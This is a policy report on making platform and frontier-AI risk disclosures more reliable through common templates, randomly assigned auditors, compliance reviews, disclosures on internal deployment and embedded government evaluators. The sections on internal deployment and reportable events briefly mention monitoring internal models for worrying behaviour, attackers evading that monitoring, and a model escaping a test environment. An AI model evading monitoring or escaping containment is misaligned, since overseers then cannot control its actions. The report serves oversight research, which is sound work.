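In the cases against Temu, AliExpress and Meta, a risk report helped officials most when they could compare it with something else, such as product tests or the company's earlier reports. Most proposed reforms would make such comparisons easier or assign someone to make them. Researchers have tested only one of the proposals below in a randomised experiment, at factories in India. The case for the others depends on experience with similar laws and practice in other industries.

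### Common templates and required metrics

Readers can't easily compare two platforms' risk reports, because each company chooses its own categories, scoring method and figures. A template with required metrics would make companies use the same headings and report the same measures.

The EU already has templates for another disclosure, the transparency reports that the DSA also requires platforms to publish. These reports count the posts and accounts platforms acted against but don't assess risk. The Commission introduced the templates in July 2025, and the first reports to use them cover the second half of that year.

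Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked eight platforms' first standardised reports against the Commission's public database of moderation decisions. The table shows each source's count of the actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their own rules, and the two counts should match.

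| Platform | Database (millions) | Report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

All eight platforms also departed from the Commission's instructions. Under the template, platforms should report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. X covered seven, and three platforms reported by country instead of by language. Carelessness may explain much of this. X's database entries got the lowest possible quality score and its report got one of the highest, so Trujillo and colleagues suspected that separate teams prepare them.

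A template's usefulness also depends on which metrics it requires. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' posts was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, meaning it caught only that share of rule-breaking posts. If YouTube's figures all describe the same posts, about 10,800 of every million broke the rules and the system caught 16 of them. It could still be 98.9% accurate because nearly all posts were harmless. The recall figure is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently from other platforms. Either way, officials can now ask YouTube to explain the figure, which they couldn't do if the template had required only accuracy.

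Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, especially of "automated" moderation, and software that checks each report before publication. Such software would have caught the PDF link that YouTube supplied where the template required user numbers. It could also flag counts that don't match the database, although someone would still have to find out which count was right.

The most useful metrics to require in the risk reports would be the ones companies have left out. Regulators could require platforms to report how many of the teenagers offered a safety tool use it, and how common a harm is in a random sample of posts. Frontier developers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, but they could report how many times they ran each test, who wrote the questions, how many attempts failed, and which planned tests they didn't run.

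When a company must report a number, it has a reason to improve the number instead of the service. For example, a platform judged by how many of its decisions users overturn on appeal could make appeals harder to file. Officials can reduce this problem by pairing metrics where improving one tends to worsen the other, as China does with its fixed limits on both harmful answers and needless refusals. They can also draw the random sample themselves.

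The cost should be modest for very large platforms, which already collect much of this data. Smaller platforms don't have to write risk reports.

### Auditors whom the company doesn't choose

The DSA lets a platform choose and pay its auditor, and replace one that finds it noncompliant. Instead, a public body could assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. The best evidence for this change comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 a court there ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories hired the auditors themselves, and by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

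Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories, most of them in textiles. They left 240 factories, chosen at random, under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
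- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The true share was 59%, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' own research centre. Nearly three-quarters of the particulate readings the auditors reported were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Only 19% of the independent engineers' readings were in that range.

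Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Factory emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

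The changes cost about $580 per factory each year, mostly for doing the audits properly. Duflo and colleagues' longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), values the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per factory, but the estimate is so rough that the scheme may have brought no net benefit.

In the EU, the Commission could assign each platform an auditor, collect a fixed fee and pay another firm to recheck some of the work. If the second firm rechecked a random fifth of the auditor's conclusions, an auditor who had wrongly passed a platform on ten duties would have an 89% chance of having at least one of those errors rechecked.

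Assigning auditors independently would achieve more if the Commission first required metrics that a second auditor could recalculate. In Gujarat, the engineers could recheck an audit by returning to the same chimney within a few weeks and comparing their reading with a legal limit. But two honest auditors could study the same safeguard on Instagram and disagree about whether it is "effective", because nobody has defined the word.

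The experiment also tested the four changes as one package, so nobody has established that a legislature could adopt random assignment without the rechecks and get the same result. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories severely, and had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of them in the year before the study. If accurate reports had not exposed factories to such penalties, auditors' honesty might have changed little.

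The market for auditors is different too. Gujarat had many small firms competing on price, while three accounting firms did most of the first DSA audits. Duflo and colleagues had no data on Gujarat's largest factories, but they expected their reforms to matter less there because the auditors were mostly big institutions with reputations to protect. Large accounting firms may be similar. There are also few of them to choose from, and some will have consulting contracts with the platform. Independent auditors who understand frontier models would be even harder to find.

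On 4 December 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on how well the DSA is working. It aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027. The non-exhaustive list of topics in *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* doesn't include risk assessments or audits.

### Reviews of whether developers keep their promises

SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside a developer to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer do this. The reviewer turns each promise in the framework into something to check, then reads internal documents, interviews staff and inspects the company's systems. In the more ambitious versions of the proposal, the company has a review every 12 months and delays certain actions, such as a release, until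 it complies in key areas.

Accounting firms know how to run such a review but have little experience of frontier AI. Groups that test models, such as METR, have that experience but know little about running such a review, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing them with accounting firms. METR employs one of the paper's authors and could benefit from this work.

Evidence that reviews would help comes from other fields, where researchers have found that employees perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell auditors about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. Nobody has tested this at an AI company. But Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its weapons safeguards for eleven months, and a reviewer checking whether each promised safeguard was running might have found it sooner.

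Reviewers could leak secrets or become a target for hackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside firms caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The usual precautions are restricting sensitive documents to a secure reading room, logging every file reviewers open, and giving each reviewer access only to what they need. Banks and cloud companies already admit outside reviewers under such rules. A compliance review rarely requires a copy of the model's weights, the asset a thief would most want.

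Some review costs are the same for companies of any size, so reviews would burden small developers most. A legislature could avoid this by requiring reviews only for developers above SB 53's revenue threshold.

A company can pass a compliance review by promising very little. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews of vague commitments could become box-ticking. One vague commitment they cite is from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions" on a model's abilities and safeguards.

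One suggested change is for companies to state the condition that would lead them to consult experts. A developer might write, "We will consult two outside virologists whenever a model solves more than 40 of our 100 test problems on dangerous viruses." This is specific, but the developer writes the problems, runs the test and scores it, so officials would have to take its word that a model had solved only 38.

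The following version passes all three tests:

> "We will release a new frontier model only after Laboratory A has tested it on 100 unpublished problems about dangerous viruses, found that it solves no more than 40, and sent the score directly to California's Office of Emergency Services."

Laboratory A stands for a named organisation that the developer doesn't control. The sentence is specific because it names the tester, the test, the limit and the recipient. Officials can verify it by comparing the laboratory's letter with the public release date. It is decision-relevant because releasing the model without a score, or with a score of 41, would break the developer's framework, and the Attorney General could then sue.

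The developer reveals very little by writing this sentence. The problems stay secret, so the developer can't train the model on them, and the laboratory can test the model on them without having its weights. The limit of 40 may be wrong, in which case the developer could raise it, but a rule requiring companies to list every change would make it hard to do so quietly.

### A full version for officials and a shorter one for the public

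A company could give officials details that it has good reason to keep from the public. This matters most for models that developers use internally, which outsiders can't test. SB 53 requires confidential summaries on internal use, but they don't have to cover any particular facts about it.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or carrying out safety research. They would give priority to four:

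- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the models the public can use?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The company would publish a short version and send regulators or trusted evaluators a fuller one, every 90 days or whenever its use of the models changed significantly. Suppose AI agents and staff make 20,000 changes to the training process in a month and experts review 95% of them. The public version could give the percentage. The fuller version would also list which parts of the process the other 1,000 changes affected, so regulators could ask why nobody had reviewed them.

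Disclosing how a company divides its computing power could reveal its plans to competitors, and describing its monitoring could help attackers evade that monitoring. But a company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a particular weakness. Charnock and colleagues therefore think a high-level public summary is feasible, and point out that companies already publish some of this information. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company.

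Even a confidential report can embarrass a company in front of its regulator, so a developer might examine its own practices less closely in order to have less to report. The longer version of the list includes a question about whether the developer has tried to defeat its own safeguards, so one that hadn't would at least have to say so.

Charnock and colleagues concede that such reports would be hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false statement could count against them later. This is probably too optimistic, because a company may expect nobody to check its report until something goes wrong. A written record does help officials after that, as California's suit against OpenAI shows.

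Regulators would at least have time to read the reports. If five developers reported every 90 days, a state office would receive about 20 reports a year, far fewer than Chinese officials handle. The office would need only a few people who understood the subject.

The British government's register of algorithms covers tools used by public bodies, and has been compulsory for central government departments since February 2024. Each entry has a simple summary and a more detailed technical section. The government at first planned to share the detailed section only on request, but now publishes both by default, according to Pi and colleagues, who compared the register with China's. No regulator reviews the entries, and there is no penalty for leaving one out.

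In 2022 two English police forces registered a tool for predicting further domestic abuse. The entry listed the data behind the tool and 46 risk factors, far more detail than any public filing in China contains. The police also promised to carry out an impact assessment before using the tool. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, and readers had to learn from other sources that the project was on hold.

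The police registered the tool while the scheme was still voluntary, so this case doesn't show how well the compulsory register works. Campaigners have also used the register to investigate government algorithms, which they couldn't have done with confidential filings. But nobody was responsible for noticing that the promised assessment was missing. A House of Lords committee recommended regular reviews of the entries and some form of penalty for incomplete ones. A fuller version sent to officials would need the same reviews and penalties, since the extra detail would be of no use if nobody read it.

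### Less freedom to decide that the duty doesn't apply

Improving the reports won't help if companies can decide that they don't have to write them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that plays a substantial part in hiring decisions, publish the results and notify applicants. But each employer judges whether its software plays a large enough part for the law to apply.

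In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these disclosures from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other employers used no such software, had decided that the law didn't cover it, or had broken the law. The researchers called this condition "null compliance".

The few published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Auditors compare the rates at which software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.8, the minimum under a common rule of thumb for fair treatment in American employment cases. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above this level. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also left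 auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city also had trouble telling who was complying. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's own agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI (Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The city has since agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

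The DSA and SB 53 leave companies less freedom than this, because their main duties depend on measurable thresholds. But companies supply some of the figures themselves. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. YouTube is far above the DSA's threshold, so the error doesn't change its duties, but a similar error could determine whether a smaller service has those duties.

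Companies have more discretion over duties that arise during the year, such as assessing a risky new feature before launch or reporting a critical safety incident. If a company decides that such a duty doesn't apply, officials may never learn about the decision.

A simple remedy would be to make companies record their decisions not to assess a risk or report an event. The rules could require a platform launching an image generator to send the Commission a page explaining why it thought no assessment was necessary. The Commission could then read the explanation on the day of the launch instead of asking months later whether the company had completed an assessment, as it had to ask X about Grok. Developers could likewise send California a short quarterly list of serious events they had decided not to report as incidents, with a reason for each.

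If every company had to write these statements, officials could receive more than they can review. The duty should therefore apply only to companies the rules already cover, and only to defined events such as the launch of a generative feature or a model's escape from a test environment. Companies would try to avoid the definitions, just as a developer could stop training slightly below a computing threshold. But officials can more easily spot a company that avoids a clear definition than one that privately decides a vague duty doesn't apply.

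### Government evaluators inside companies

Companies decide what to put in all the written disclosures. Current proposals in the US Congress would address this weakness by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. METR learned a lot from internal data and interviews at Anthropic, but Anthropic set the terms of its access, whereas an evaluator with a legal right of access wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill.

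Such an evaluator could compare a model report with the test logs it was based on. If a developer had run twelve versions of a test and reported only the three most reassuring, the evaluator could see the other nine. The evaluator could also raise concerns while the developer was still preparing a release.

The researchers in Gujarat ran a second experiment, in which retired staff of the pollution regulator made extra visits to randomly chosen factories. The results suggest that regulators should not expect too much from access alone. Inspectors visited these factories 3.1 times a year, against 1.4 times for the others, and the regulator cited them for violations more than twice as often. But in a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in pollution. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a reduction as large as the one from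 better audits.

The researchers thought extra inspections had little effect because several steps lay between a visit and a serious penalty. The factories received more warnings but not significantly more closures or other costly sanctions. California would face the same problem if it sent evaluators into AI companies without gaining the power to delay a release.

Governments would also have to compete with the companies for staff, and the evaluators they hired might grow too close to the company employees they saw every day. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat limits an audit firm to three consecutive years at one factory, and a government could rotate its evaluators similarly. It would also need rules on when evaluators could join companies they had inspected.

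Evaluators would see the industry's most valuable secrets, including unreleased models. The precautions for compliance reviews would also apply here, and a government can vet its staff and prosecute those who leak. Small developers need not be affected, because a government with few qualified evaluators would have strong reason to send those evaluators to the handful of companies with the most capable models.

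The public might learn nothing from evaluators who reported only to their own agency. A rule could require evaluators to say publicly whether the company left anything out of each risk report that would change a reader's view of the risk. An evaluator who had seen Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had sped up its research could have said yes without revealing the number.
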